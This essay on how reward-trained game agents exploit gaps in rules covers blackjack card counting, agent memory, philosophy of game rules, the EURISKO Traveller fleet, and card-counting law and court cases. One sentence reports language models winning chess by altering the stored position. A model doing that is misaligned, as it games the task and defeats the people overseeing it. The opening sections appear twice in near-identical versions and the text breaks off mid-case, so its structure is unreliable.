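# Keeping learned game-playing agents within the rules: exploiting what the rules leave open, and detecting it

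## Rule-breaking, rule-exploiting and compliant play in learned agents

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. For a long time, programmers wrote the strategies by hand. A learned agent develops its own strategy, usually through reinforcement learning. It plays a very large number of games, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and gradually comes to favour whatever earned the reward. Programs trained this way now play Go better than any human. They also create a fairness problem for the people who run games, because the reward measures winning, and a player can win in ways the organisers never meant to allow.

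Blackjack is a convenient example of this. Each player tries to finish with a higher total than the casino's dealer without going over 21. Number cards count at face value, court cards count 10, and an ace counts 1 or 11. The player may draw another card, stand, double the bet in return for exactly one more card, or split a pair into two hands. The dealer must draw on 16 or less and stand on 17 or more. The dealer deals from the shoe, a stack of several decks shuffled together, and reshuffles only after dealing a good part of it.

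*Rule-breaking play* violates a written rule. A card player does this, for example, by nicking the edges of the aces to recognise them before the dealer turns them over. Language models have done something similar in chess by altering the stored position of a game in order to win.

*Rule-exploiting play* violates no written rule but gains from something that the rule-makers or the other players did not mean to allow. Card counting in blackjack is an example. The counter keeps a mental tally of the cards dealt, uses it to estimate what remains in the shoe, and bets more when the remaining cards favour her. Casinos dislike this, though what they can do about it depends on local law. *Blackjack in Holland Casino's* (van der Genugten, 1995), a mathematical study of the game as Dutch casinos offered it, notes that the house strictly forbade pencil and paper, but this did not stop players from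 counting in their heads. Dealers could also reshuffle earlier than usual, and did so only when professional counters joined the table.

Another player has memorised basic strategy, a chart that gives one move for each combination of the player's hand and the dealer's visible card. He bets the same amount every round, and cards from earlier rounds don't affect his bets or moves. This is *compliant play*, which follows both the written rules and any fairness constraint the organisers have added, such as "bets and moves must not depend on cards from earlier rounds".

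The distinction between the counter and the chart player depends on what someone intended, which is often not written down. The card marker is much easier to distinguish from the other two.

### What training produces

Training produces a *policy*, which maps what the agent has observed to the probabilities of its next actions. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) describes this using the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for games with hidden information. The agent never sees the game's true state *s* directly. It sees an observation *o* = Ω(*s*), and several different states can give the same observation. In blackjack, for example, the state includes every card left in the shoe, but a hand of 16 against a dealer's ten looks the same whether many tens remain or almost none. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected sum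 of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

*Blackjack Betting Agent* (2025), the write-up of a student project at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, shows the mechanics in a simple form. The students had no collection of recorded hands, so they built a simulator and let the agent play in it. The agent received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or +2 and −2 after a double. If it split a pair, then won one hand and lost the other, the rewards would add up to 0 and it would learn nothing about how it had played either hand. The students therefore tracked the hands separately and gave each its own reward once the dealer had finished. Without being shown the basic strategy chart, the agent learned one very close to it, though it could not beat basic strategy.

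The students give no figures for this, and it would be weak evidence on its own. But *Learning to Play Blackjack* (2026) reports something similar for Q-learning, a method that keeps updating its estimate of each action's value in each situation. Its agents reached expert-level win rates in an eight-deck game when they received the possible actions one at a time, in an order a language model planned.

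Both procedures make an action more probable when reward follows it, without testing whether the action was fair. A unit won by counting cards raises the probability by the same amount as a unit won by knowing when to stand on 12.

A reward-trained blackjack agent will not necessarily count cards. Counting helps only if cards do not go back into the shoe after each draw and the agent can act on the count. The blackjack task in *PARL* (2025), a study of language models as reinforcement-learning agents, uses an infinite deck, so earlier cards don't help predict the next one. *Learning to Play Blackjack* leaves counting and bet sizes to future work. In the Illinois project, a second agent learned to size its bets using a count that the students supplied, and on average it did better than a conventional counter. To learn to count by itself, an agent also needs memory.

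Memory comes in more than one form. A recurrent network carries a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it passes from each step to the next. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023), in *POPGym*, a collection of test games for agents with memory, describe the cycle: the network takes the current input together with the old hidden state and produces an output together with a new hidden state. In symbols,

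*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), and the next action depends on *h*ₜ.

If one number in *h* goes up by 1 whenever a low card appears and down by 1 whenever a high card appears, the network is keeping a count. Training can produce this count just by rewarding behaviour that the count makes possible.

A language-model agent more often keeps its memory as text. *PARL* defines the agent's policy as the task description joined to the history of its interactions so far, all of which goes back into the model before each decision. An overseer (the person or system that judges whether an agent has complied) can read that history, unlike a hidden state, but still cannot see what the model infers from it before placing a bet.

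Researchers have built tasks that reward card counting. In Count Recall, one of the games in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), the agent sees one new card each turn and is rewarded for saying how many times some other card has already appeared, so it has to learn an internal counter for each type of card. Higher Lower, from the original *POPGym* collection, is closer to card counting in a casino. The agent only has to guess whether the next card will rank higher or lower than the last, but an agent with memory can improve its guesses by keeping a count.

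Counting cards may not help an agent much in Higher Lower. Monteiro and colleagues trained an agent without memory on the game, and it guessed right 72% of the time. Small language models that received the full history of cards guessed right 73% to 74% of the time, and the difference in average reward was much smaller than the variation between episodes. Most of the skill in this game needs no memory (after a 3, for example, the better guess is higher). The language models weren't trained on the game, so a good counter would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with a memory is using it to count.

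The last property of a learned policy that matters for fairness is its opacity. In an essay on whether game-playing programs really play, Lantz uses the blackjack basic strategy card as his example of a strategy. The card lists the move for every situation, but he considers it obviously not a player. A trained network is also a complete set of instructions, but they take the form of numerical weights that nobody wrote, and nobody can read a move off them without running the network.

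Lantz's other example is KataGo, a superhuman Go program that a mediocre amateur can beat using a trick that Tony Wang and colleagues demonstrated. Lantz blames the flaw on the program's inability to see the game from outside, a philosophical claim that is open to doubt. Even if he is wrong about the cause, people who had full access to the network did not know it had this weakness.

Trying every situation and writing down the answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a six-deck shoe has about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ possible compositions, according to van der Genugten. A policy that ignores the shoe's composition fits in a one-page table, but the table for a policy that responds to it would be too large to print.

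### How card counting works

Card counting works because the player's odds depend on which cards remain in the shoe. Tens and aces help the player by making a "blackjack" (an ace and a ten-valued card as the first two cards) more likely. The player usually wins 3 to 2 on a blackjack but loses only the ordinary stake to the dealer's. Tens and aces also make the dealer, who must draw on 16, more likely to go over 21. Low cards have the opposite effects, so the player's odds improve as low cards are dealt.

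Most card counters use Hi-Lo. According to *Variations on the Reinforcement Learning performance of Blackjack* (2023), Harvey Dubner introduced it at a computer conference in Las Vegas in 1963 as a simplification of an earlier method of Edward Thorp's. Each card that appears has a value of +1, 0 or −1. The table lists those values beside the weights van der Genugten obtained by fitting the expected result of a round, under basic strategy, to the composition of the shoe.

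| Card | Hi-Lo value | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | −1 | −0.34 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.19 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.22 |
| 4 | +1 | +0.27 |
| 5 | +1 | +0.35 |
| 6 | +1 | +0.23 |
| 7 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 10, J, Q, K | −1 | −0.22 |

Dividing a value in the right-hand column by the number of cards left gives the effect of removing one card of that rank on the player's expectation. Removing a five from a full six-deck shoe leaves 311 cards and improves the player's expectation by 0.35/311, or about 0.11% of the stake. Hi-Lo rounds these weights crudely, but its correlation with them is 0.96. Human counters need the rounding but networks don't, so a network that learned to count from reward alone could learn weights closer to the right-hand column, or some other scheme that works about as well. Searching that network for Hi-Lo's values of +1, 0 and −1 might therefore find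 nothing.

The counter starts at zero after each shuffle and adds the value of every card she sees. Suppose the first round shows 5, king, 3, 6, 9, 2, ace, 4. Their values are +1, −1, +1, +1, 0, +1, −1, +1, so the *running count* is +3.

A given running count matters more when fewer decks remain, so the counter divides it by the number of decks left to get the *true count*. A running count of +12 gives a true count of +2 with six decks left and +4 with three.

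The value of a true count depends on the player's expected loss before counting. With basic strategy and equal stakes, van der Genugten's simulations of the six-deck Dutch game give a loss of 0.50% to 0.55% of the stake per round, close to the usual figure of half a percent for the house edge. A player who copies the dealer's rule instead loses about 5.6%. *Optimal Blackjack Betting Strategies Through Dynamic Programming and Expected Utility Theory* (Bordeu and Castro, 2025) reports a loss of 0.79% for an eight-deck game that does not allow doubling after a split.

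Bordeu and Castro then calculated the expected result for 50,000 sampled shoes and set it against the true count *c*. For counts between 2 and 9 the relation is close to a straight line:

- with basic strategy throughout, expected gain ≈ 0.37% × *c* − 0.53%;
- with play adapted to the exact contents of the shoe, expected gain ≈ 0.52% × *c* − 0.65%.

At a true count of +2 the basic-strategy player is therefore ahead by about 0.2% of the stake, and at +4 by about 0.9%. The round turns favourable at +2, which happens in roughly 17% of rounds. In van der Genugten's figures for six decks, the break-even point is +1.3 and the starting loss is 0.61% in the approximation he used there, which implies a gain of about 0.47% per unit of true count. I would not expect the two calculations to agree exactly, because they differ in rules and method. Half a percent per unit is a reasonable approximation,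 though a little high for a player who always follows the chart.

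## Rule-breaking, rule-exploiting and compliant play in learned agents

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. For a long time, programmers wrote these agents' strategies by hand. A learned agent develops its own strategy, usually through reinforcement learning, in which it plays a very large number of games, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and increasingly repeats whatever earned the reward. Programs trained this way now play Go better than any human. They also create a fairness problem for the people who run games, because the reward measures winning, and a player can win in ways the organisers never meant to allow.

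Blackjack is a convenient example of this. Each player plays against the casino's dealer and tries to finish with a higher total than the dealer without going over 21. Number cards count at face value, jacks, queens and kings count 10, and an ace counts 1 or 11. The player may draw another card, stand, double the bet in return for exactly one more card, or split a pair into two hands. The dealer must draw on 16 or less and stand on 17 or more. The cards come from the shoe, a stack of several decks shuffled together, and the dealer reshuffles only after dealing a large part of it.

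*Rule-breaking play* violates a written rule, as when a card player nicks the edges of the aces to recognise them before the dealer turns them over. Language models have broken rules in chess by altering the stored position in order to win.

*Rule-exploiting play* violates no written rule but gains from something that the rule-makers or the other players did not mean to allow. Card counting in blackjack is an example. The counter keeps a mental tally of the cards dealt, uses it to estimate what remains in the shoe, and bets more when the remaining cards favour her. Casinos dislike this, though what they can legally do about it depends on local law. *Blackjack in Holland Casino's* (van der Genugten, 1995) analysed Dutch casinos that strictly forbade pencil and paper but did not forbid counting in one's head. Dealers there could also reshuffle earlier than usual, but did so only when professional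 counters joined the table.

*Compliant play* keeps both to the written rules and to any fairness constraint that the organisers have added, such as "bets and moves must not depend on cards from earlier rounds". For example, a blackjack player might memorise basic strategy, a chart that gives one move for each combination of the player's hand and the dealer's visible card, and stake the same amount every round. He follows the rules and also meets this constraint, because cards from earlier rounds don't affect his bets or moves.

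The card marker is much easier to classify than the counter or the chart player, because telling those two apart depends on what someone intended, and intentions are often not written down.

### What training produces

Training produces a *policy* π, which maps what the agent has observed to the probabilities of its next actions. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) describes this using the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for games with hidden information. The agent never sees the game's true state *s* directly. Instead, a function Ω turns the state into an observation *o* = Ω(*s*), and several different states can give the same observation. In blackjack, for example, the state includes every card left in the shoe, but a hand of 16 against a dealer's ten looks the same whether many tens remain or almost none. Training looks for the policy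 that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

*Blackjack Betting Agent* (2025), a student project report from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, describes a simple case of an agent learning from rewards alone. The students had no collection of recorded hands, so they built a simulator for the agent to play in. The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or +2 and −2 after a double. When it split a pair, a win on one hand and a loss on the other added up to 0, so it learned nothing about how it had played either. The students fixed this by tracking the hands separately and assigning the rewards once the dealer had finished. The agent ended up with a chart very close to basic strategy but could not beat it.

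The students give no figures for this, and it would be weak evidence on its own. But *Learning to Play Blackjack* (2026) reports something similar for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. Its agents reached expert-level win rates in an eight-deck game when they received the possible actions one at a time, in an order a language model had planned.

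Neither procedure tests whether an action is fair. Both make an action more probable because reward followed it, and a unit won by counting cards raises that probability as much as a unit won by knowing when to stand on 12.

A reward-trained blackjack agent does not necessarily count cards. Counting helps only if cards do not go back into the shoe after each draw and the agent can act on what it learns from them. The blackjack task in *PARL* (2025), a study of language models as reinforcement-learning agents, uses an infinite deck, so the cards already drawn carry no information about the next one. *Learning to Play Blackjack* leaves counting and bet sizes to future work. In the student project *Blackjack Betting Agent*, the agent learned to size its bets by a count and on average did better than a conventional counter, but the students had supplied the count. To learn counting by itself,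 an agent would also need memory.

Memory comes in more than one form. A recurrent network carries a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it passes from each step to the next. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023), in *POPGym*, a collection of test games for agents with memory, describe the cycle: the network takes the current input together with the old hidden state and produces an output together with a new hidden state. In symbols,

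*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), and the next action depends on *h*ₜ.

If one number in *h* goes up by 1 whenever a low card appears and down by 1 whenever a high card appears, the network is keeping a count. It can learn to do this without being trained to count, as long as training rewards behaviour that the count makes possible.

A language-model agent often keeps its memory as text. *PARL* defines the agent's policy as the task description joined to the history of its interactions so far. An overseer (the person or system that judges whether an agent has complied) can read that history, unlike a hidden state, but still cannot see what the model infers from it before placing a bet.

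Researchers have built tasks around this skill. In Count Recall, one of the games in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), the agent sees a new card each turn and is rewarded for reporting how many times a given card has already appeared, so it has to learn an internal counter for each type of card. Higher Lower, from Morad and colleagues, is closer to card counting in a casino. The agent guesses whether the next card will rank higher or lower than the last. It doesn't have to report a count, but if it has memory, it can improve its guesses by keeping one.

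Counting cards may not gain an agent much. Monteiro and colleagues trained an agent without memory on Higher Lower, and it guessed right 72% of the time. Small language models that received the full history of cards guessed right 73% to 74% of the time, and the difference in average reward was well below the variation between episodes. Most of the skill in this game, such as guessing higher after a 3, needs no memory. The language models had not been trained on the game, so a good counter would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with a memory is using it to count.

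A learned policy is also opaque. Blackjack's basic strategy fits on a card that lists the move for every situation. Lantz, in an essay on whether game-playing programs really play, uses that card as an example of a strategy that is obviously not a player. A trained network is a complete set of instructions too, but its instructions are numerical weights that nobody wrote, and nobody can read a move off them without running the network.

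The main example in Lantz's essay is KataGo, a superhuman Go program that a mediocre amateur can beat with a trick that Tony Wang and colleagues demonstrated. Lantz blames the flaw on the program's inability to see the game from outside, a philosophical claim that is open to doubt. Even if that claim is wrong, the example shows that a program can be far better than its makers at a game and still have a weakness that one could not detect from its record of wins.

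Trying every situation and recording the answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a six-deck shoe has about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ possible compositions by van der Genugten's count. A policy that ignores the shoe's composition fits in a one-page table, but the table for a policy that responds to it would be too large to print.

### How card counting works

Counting works because the player's odds depend on which cards remain. Tens and aces help the player. They make a blackjack (an ace and a ten-valued card as the first two cards) more likely. A blackjack usually pays the player 3 to 2, while the dealer's blackjack wins only the player's original stake. Tens and aces also make the dealer, who must draw on 16, more likely to go over 21. Low cards do the reverse, so the player's odds improve as low cards leave the shoe.

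The most common card-counting scheme is Hi-Lo. Harvey Dubner introduced it at a computer conference in Las Vegas in 1963 as a simplification of Edward Thorp's earlier method, according to *Variations on the Reinforcement Learning performance of Blackjack* (2023). Hi-Lo gives each card a value of +1, 0 or −1. The table lists these values beside the weights van der Genugten obtained by fitting the expected result of a round under basic strategy to the composition of the shoe.

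| Card | Hi-Lo value | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | −1 | −0.34 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.19 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.22 |
| 4 | +1 | +0.27 |
| 5 | +1 | +0.35 |
| 6 | +1 | +0.23 |
| 7 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 10, J, Q, K | −1 | −0.22 |

Dividing a value in the right-hand column by the number of cards left gives the change in the player's expectation when that card is removed. Removing one five from a full six-deck shoe leaves 311 cards and improves the expectation by 0.35/311, or about 0.11% of the stake. Hi-Lo rounds these weights crudely but tracks them well, with a correlation of 0.96. Only human counters need the rounding, so a network that learned to count from reward alone could settle on weights nearer the right-hand column, or on some other scheme that works about as well. Searching that network for Hi-Lo's values of +1, 0 and −1 might find nothing, even though it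 counts cards.

The card counter starts at zero after each shuffle and adds the value of every card she sees. Suppose the first round shows 5, king, 3, 6, 9, 2, ace and 4. The values are +1, −1, +1, +1, 0, +1, −1 and +1, so the *running count* is +3.

A running count of +3 matters little when nearly the whole shoe remains, but much more when only one deck is left. So the counter divides the running count by the number of decks remaining to get the *true count*. A running count of +12 gives a true count of +2 with six decks left and +4 with three.

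The value of a true count depends on the player's expected loss without counting. With basic strategy and equal stakes, van der Genugten's simulations of the six-deck Dutch game give a loss of 0.50% to 0.55% of the stake per round, close to the usual figure of half a percent for the house edge. A player who copies the dealer's rule loses about 5.6%. *Optimal Blackjack Betting Strategies Through Dynamic Programming and Expected Utility Theory* (Bordeu and Castro, 2025) finds a somewhat larger loss than van der Genugten for basic strategy, 0.79%, in an eight-deck game that does not allow doubling after a split.

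They then calculated the expected result for 50,000 sampled shoes and set it against the true count *c*. For counts between 2 and 9 the relation is close to a straight line:

- with basic strategy throughout, expected gain ≈ 0.37% × *c* − 0.53%;
- with play adapted to the contents of the shoe, expected gain ≈ 0.52% × *c* − 0.65%.

At a true count of +2 the basic-strategy player is therefore ahead by about 0.2% of the stake, and at +4 by about 0.95%. Betting becomes favourable at +2, and the count is at least that high in roughly 17% of rounds. The older Dutch calculation uses an approximation in which the player starts with a loss of 0.61% and breaks even at +1.3, which implies a gain of about 0.47% per unit. The two studies differ in rules and method, so exact agreement would be surprising. Half a percent per unit of true count is a reasonable round estimate, though a little high for a player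 who always follows the basic-strategy chart.

Most of a card counter's gain comes from varying the size of the bet. Van der Genugten tested a simple rule in which the player stakes the table minimum up to a true count of 1.3 and the table maximum above it. With a maximum of fifty times the minimum, the player gained an average of about 0.07 minimum stakes per round in his simulation of 50 million shoes, while a player who always staked the minimum lost about 0.005. With a maximum of only twice the minimum, the counter still loses.

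The count also changes how some hands are played. Under basic strategy, a player draws on 16 against a dealer's ten, but the advantage over standing is only about a thousandth of the stake, and a counter stands as soon as the true count rises above zero. At +3 she takes insurance, a side bet that a dealer showing an ace has blackjack, which a basic-strategy player always declines. Above +4½ she splits a pair of tens against a six, breaking up a total of 20, which looks like a mistake to anyone who is not counting. These departures add little. In Bordeu and Castro's game, adapting play perfectly to the cards left in the shoe cuts the average loss from 0.79% to 0.56%, so a player who always stakes the same amount still loses on average.

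### A four-card game

Blackjack's margins are small, and calculating them exactly requires a computer. A much smaller game has the same structure and takes a few lines to solve.

A dealer shuffles two red and two black cards and deals two of them, one at a time. Before the first card is dealt, the player must bet 1 unit on red, winning 1 unit if the card is red and losing 1 if it is black. Before the second card, the player may make the same bet again or pass.

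The compulsory bet is worth nothing on average, since two of the four cards are red. The optional bet is also worth nothing on average to a player without memory, because the second card is red half the time over many deals. Staking, passing and any random mixture of the two therefore all have an expected value of 0. Knowing that this is the second draw does not help such a player, because the odds depend on the colour of the card already drawn.

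| First card | Probability | Chance that the second card is red | Expected value of staking | Choice of a player who remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3 | Stake |
| Red | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 | Pass |

A player who cannot tell the two rows apart gets their average, which is 0. A player who remembers takes the upper row and declines the lower one, and gains

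1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6 unit per deal.

That sixth of a unit is the whole value of memory in this game, and it is much larger than the fractions of a percent in blackjack. The player needs to remember only one bit, which can be either the card's colour or whether the compulsory bet won, since the result of the bet reveals the colour.

An agent with a hidden state, trained by reward over enough play, should learn to stake after black and pass after red without its designers instructing it to remember anything.

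Now suppose the organisers decide that the choice before the second draw must not depend on the first card. They have to enforce this constraint by arranging the agent's inputs, memory or training so that the dependence cannot arise or is removed. They also have to tell whether an agent obeys it. Organisers who build the agent themselves, without memory, solve both problems at once. A casino that admits somebody else's agent sees only the cards and bets, and perhaps a file of weights, and has to judge from those whether the agent is counting cards.

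## Deciding which advantages to forbid and wording the rule

A card counter breaks no written rule, so an organiser who wants to stop her must first decide whether she is doing anything wrong, and then decide exactly what to forbid. The second decision matters more for a program than for a person, because a program will not learn an expectation that nobody has written down or trained into it.

### Whether exploiting a gap is wrong

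Formalists in the philosophy of sport hold that the written rules fully define a game. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as trying to reach a goal by permitted means only, when easier means are available. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then he would not be playing golf. On this view, a player who breaks a rule has stopped playing, and one who follows every rule, as a card counter does, is playing properly, whatever the other players think. Formalism also has a practical advantage for tournament organizers, because developers can find out in advance what their programs may do.

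Fred D'Agostino objected in "The Ethos of Games" (1981) that written rules do not settle how people apply them. The rules of basketball restrict physical contact, but players and referees tolerate a good deal of it. D'Agostino calls the unofficial customs for applying the rules the game's *ethos* and counts them as part of the game, so someone who has only read the rulebook does not yet know how to play.

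The best formalist reply is that customs matter, but only as evidence of which rules are in force. *Formalism Conventionalized* defends Suits this way. It explains how players select and adapt their rules using the philosopher David Lewis's account of how people settle on a shared practice because each expects the others to follow it. On this view, tolerated contact in basketball is permitted because the rule players actually follow is looser than the printed one. The reply doesn't help the casino much, because a custom against card counting would be a rule in force only if the players shared it, and card counters don't share it.

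The same disagreement is a problem for D'Agostino. An ethos is what some group accepts, and casino managers and card counters accept different things. Somebody has to choose whose customs matter, and must base that choice on something other than the customs.

Robert Simon's version of internalism relies on the principles that best explain why a game has its rules, rather than on a poll of the participants. The rules of blackjack let players choose whether to draw, stand, double or split, which would be odd if the game were not partly a test of judgement about cards. That favours allowing card counting. But a casino can answer that the rules exist to sell an evening's entertainment at a small and predictable price, and that counting defeats this purpose. Simon's defenders can fairly say that judges also disagree about statutes and still have better and worse reasons. Even so, an organiser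 who needs an answer before the tournament starts may find good reasons for either one.

In *The right way to play a game*, Nguyen argues that the rules tell players what the game is but not how to interpret it, a distinction this dispute tends to blur. A learned agent has to be guided mostly by the rules. A human newcomer picks up the ethos from other people's reactions, but an agent trained only on winnings receives no signal when it offends someone. Organisers can still use the ethos to decide what to write down.

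### A program that won within the rules

The organisers of a science-fiction war game had to rewrite their rules in the early 1980s. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments of the game *Traveller*, each contestant designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget, and the fleets then fought. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University designed his with help from a program called EURISKO. The program searched for designs using rules of thumb, which it could also revise; it was not a reinforcement learner.

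According to an abstract reproduced in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*, EURISKO worked within several hundred rules, and its fleet won a six-round, single-elimination national tournament in July 1981. Eric Drexler, quoted in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, says that the other contestants laughed at the fleet before they lost to it, and that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Lenat credited himself with 60% of the design and EURISKO with 40%, according to a comment in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*.

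Drexler reports that the sponsors changed the rules in 1982. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by someone who ran such tournaments, shows the kind of change being discussed. Plain "rocks" armed with nuclear missiles were winning instead of the large, elegant warships players had expected. Missiles weighed nothing under the existing rules, so a one-ton turret could reload forever, and some battles passed 400 turns without a result. Housman proposed allowing ten missiles per launcher and making any others take up space, at 30 to the ton. Some ships were statistically impossible to hit, so he proposed that an extreme dice roll should always give the attacker a chance. Designers were also buying single batteries of many different weapons, only because the damage rules wore a single battery down in steps. He proposed that one hit should destroy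 a small battery outright.

All three proposals remove the gain without restricting the designer's methods. They apply equally whether a program or a person designed the fleet, and a referee can check them by reading the ship's design. Housman took a different approach to robot pilots, which many players had used to get round a limit on the number of pilots. He suggested making the ban on robots "more specific" but gave no wording.

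A reworded rule can have new gaps of its own. One commenter on the draft pointed out that, under Housman's wording, the extreme roll would still do no damage to a heavily armoured ship. Another warned that changing the rules for the largest guns could start disputes.

It is uncertain how many of these changes the sponsors adopted. Housman had tried them in consolation rounds and was waiting for official approval. Pete, a *Traveller* player who tried to reconstruct both tournaments, found that accounts disagreed about whether any special rules applied, and guessed "no" for 1981 and "probably" for 1982. He also records that Lenat's fleet won again in 1982, so any changes the sponsors made did not stop it.

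### Which advantages seem unfair in a machine

Anyone who read the rules could have used weightless missiles, but people disagree more about advantages that belong to the machine itself. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews arguments over matches between humans and programs in backgammon, chess, Go and video games. It starts from a common view in sport that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. For example, chess would be unfair if the player who could lift more weight received better pieces, but strength is not an unfair advantage in weightlifting. The paper then lists seven dimensions on which a human and a program can differ. The right-hand column applies each to a blackjack program that counts cards.

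| Dimension | What it compares | The counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives, and in what form | Sees the same cards as everyone, though it need not look up to catch them |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | Makes the same bets and moves |
| Experience | Time spent playing this game and similar ones | May have played millions of simulated hands |
| Knowledge | Access to facts that others have compiled | May store exact card weights and a full strategy chart |
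| Compute | Processing power and storage | Can track every rank without error |
| Psychological | Effects of fear, fatigue and other states | Does not tire or panic |
| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | Has less of it, but blackjack needs little |

Canaan and colleagues observe that contests between humans usually regulate input and output, for example through weight classes or bans on certain drugs, and treat differences on the other dimensions as skill. People praise a person who knows more theory or calculates further ahead, but may consider a machine with the same strengths unfair. Almost all of the counting program's advantages are on these other dimensions.

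This apparent double standard has some justification, because rule-makers often rely on human limits without writing them down. The Dutch casinos that banned pencil and paper could tolerate mental counting because few customers do it well. A program would do it perfectly at every table, so the same rule would have a very different effect.

It is hard to equalise a match between a human and a program, whether by giving the human the program's resources or by restricting the program. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, used stored tables of openings and endgames, so perhaps Kasparov should have had them too. Some philosophers hold that a resource counts equally towards a thinker's abilities whether it is inside or outside the head. Canaan and colleagues take this idea to an absurd conclusion, a "human versus AI" match in which one algorithm picks the moves for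 both sides. The alternative is to deny the program every technique that seems like mere calculation. But anyone can describe any program as following instructions on a piece of paper, so by this standard nothing it did would count as playing well. Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness would require a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a human history.

Their conclusion is convincing as a warning against inferring human-level intelligence from a win, which was their main point. An organiser need not consider every dimension, since not all of them matter in every game. In blackjack, comparing agents with humans does not settle what to forbid, because casinos object to human card counters too. The organiser has to decide whether information from earlier rounds should affect play at all, no matter who remembers it.

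### Where institutions draw the line

Duplicate bridge, in which several pairs of partners play the same deals, treats memory as a skill and prohibits help with it. Law 40, *Partnership Understandings*, of the World Bridge Federation's *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017* lets a player take into account the legal auction (the bidding before play) and, subject to exclusions elsewhere in the laws, the cards he has seen. Unless the regulating authority provides otherwise, he is not entitled to "any aids to his memory, calculation or technique" during the auction and play. He may not even look at his own system card, the list of agreed methods that his side discloses to its opponents. A player may therefore count the spades that have been played, but he may not write the number down.

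Law 40 combines a rule about sources of information with a rule about tools. The rule about sources transfers easily to a program, but the rule about tools depends on a boundary between the player and his equipment, which a program doesn't have. If a stored table counts as an aid, a network's weights might too, and no program could play. But the rule forbids very little if nothing inside the program counts as an aid.

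Nevada had to decide quickly which advantages to forbid. In *High-Tech Casino Advantage Play*, Schnell-Davis (2012) describes how casinos at Lake Tahoe detained several winning blackjack players in May 1977 and found electronic devices strapped to their thighs. Five months after receiving the devices, the FBI reported that they were computers programmed to predict blackjack strategy. Because the computers did not interfere with the game, they were not cheating devices, and the authorities had to drop the charges.

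Nevada law still defines cheating as altering the elements of chance, the method of selection or the criteria that determine a game's result or payments. The state's supreme court concluded in 1983 that a card counter alters none of these, because she only applies mental skill to information that every player has. As Schnell-Davis points out, the older law did not distinguish between predicting with a device and without one, so the same reasoning protected computers used for prediction. New Jersey banned these computers by regulation in 1983. Nevada followed in 1985 with a criminal statute that took three weeks to pass.

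The Nevada Legislature's earlier wording covered "any device to assist" in keeping track of the cards played, which taken literally might include a pencil. The current text, in its *Crimes and Liabilities Concerning Gaming*, limits the hardware to computerized, electronic, electrical or mechanical devices but extends the rule to any software. The device or software must be designed or programmed to obtain an advantage, for example by tracking cards or analysing strategy. Players may legally do the same calculations in their heads, and the law exempts whatever the state's gaming commission permits. A first offence is a felony, and a later one carries one to six years in prison.

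An organiser who admits software agents cannot simply copy this statute, because every entrant is software. The ban might cover a program that only looks up moves on the basic strategy chart as well as one that counts cards. That depends on what "advantage" means, which Schnell-Davis considers a problem in its own right. The chart program gains an advantage if the word means better odds than an unaided player would have, but not if it means an edge over the casino.

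Two court cases show how differently judges can treat unwritten expectations. Kenneth Uston, a card counter, sued after the Resorts casino in Atlantic City barred him from its blackjack tables in January 1979. In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that state law gave a public commission the exclusive authority to set the rules of casino games, including methods of play. The commission's blackjack rules were so detailed that they covered the dealer's tone of voice. Uston had broken none of them, so the casino could not exclude him for counting cards.

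The judges expressly left open whether the commission could ban card counters, and listed what it should weigh: the casinos' need for a reasonable profit, fair odds, wide participation and public confidence, which would suffer further if casinos mistakenly excluded people who were not counting. Changing the rules of the game was another remedy, and it required no judgement about anyone's methods. Uston's odds had improved sharply because a new rule, in force from 5 January 1979, restricted reshuffling. The casino conceded that different rules could remove nearly all of a counter's advantage, but said that they would slow the game and cut its profits. Like Housman's limit on missiles, such rules would have removed the gain without banning the player.

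Other jurisdictions have set different limits on how casinos may respond to card counters. According to Gambling and the Law's *Dealing With Card-Counters*, an Australian casino made one player bet exactly A$25 on every hand, while a New Zealand court stopped a casino from taking any countermeasures against a counter, including using continuous shuffling machines.

The second case concerned Phil Ivey, a professional gambler who won about £7.7 million at a London casino in 2012. He was playing Punto Banco, a game of chance in which customers bet on one of two hands, "player" or "banker". The backs of the cards were very slightly asymmetrical. Ivey's companion, pretending to be superstitious, persuaded the croupier to turn the sevens, eights and nines the opposite way from the rest, and Ivey asked to keep the same cards. The machine that shuffled them did not rotate them, so he could tell before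 betting whether the next card was high. Used perfectly, this technique gave the player an edge of about 6.5%, whereas the casino normally had an edge of roughly 1%. In the next five shoes, 105 of his 127 bets on "player" (83%) were accurate. High cards make up only about 23% of the deck.

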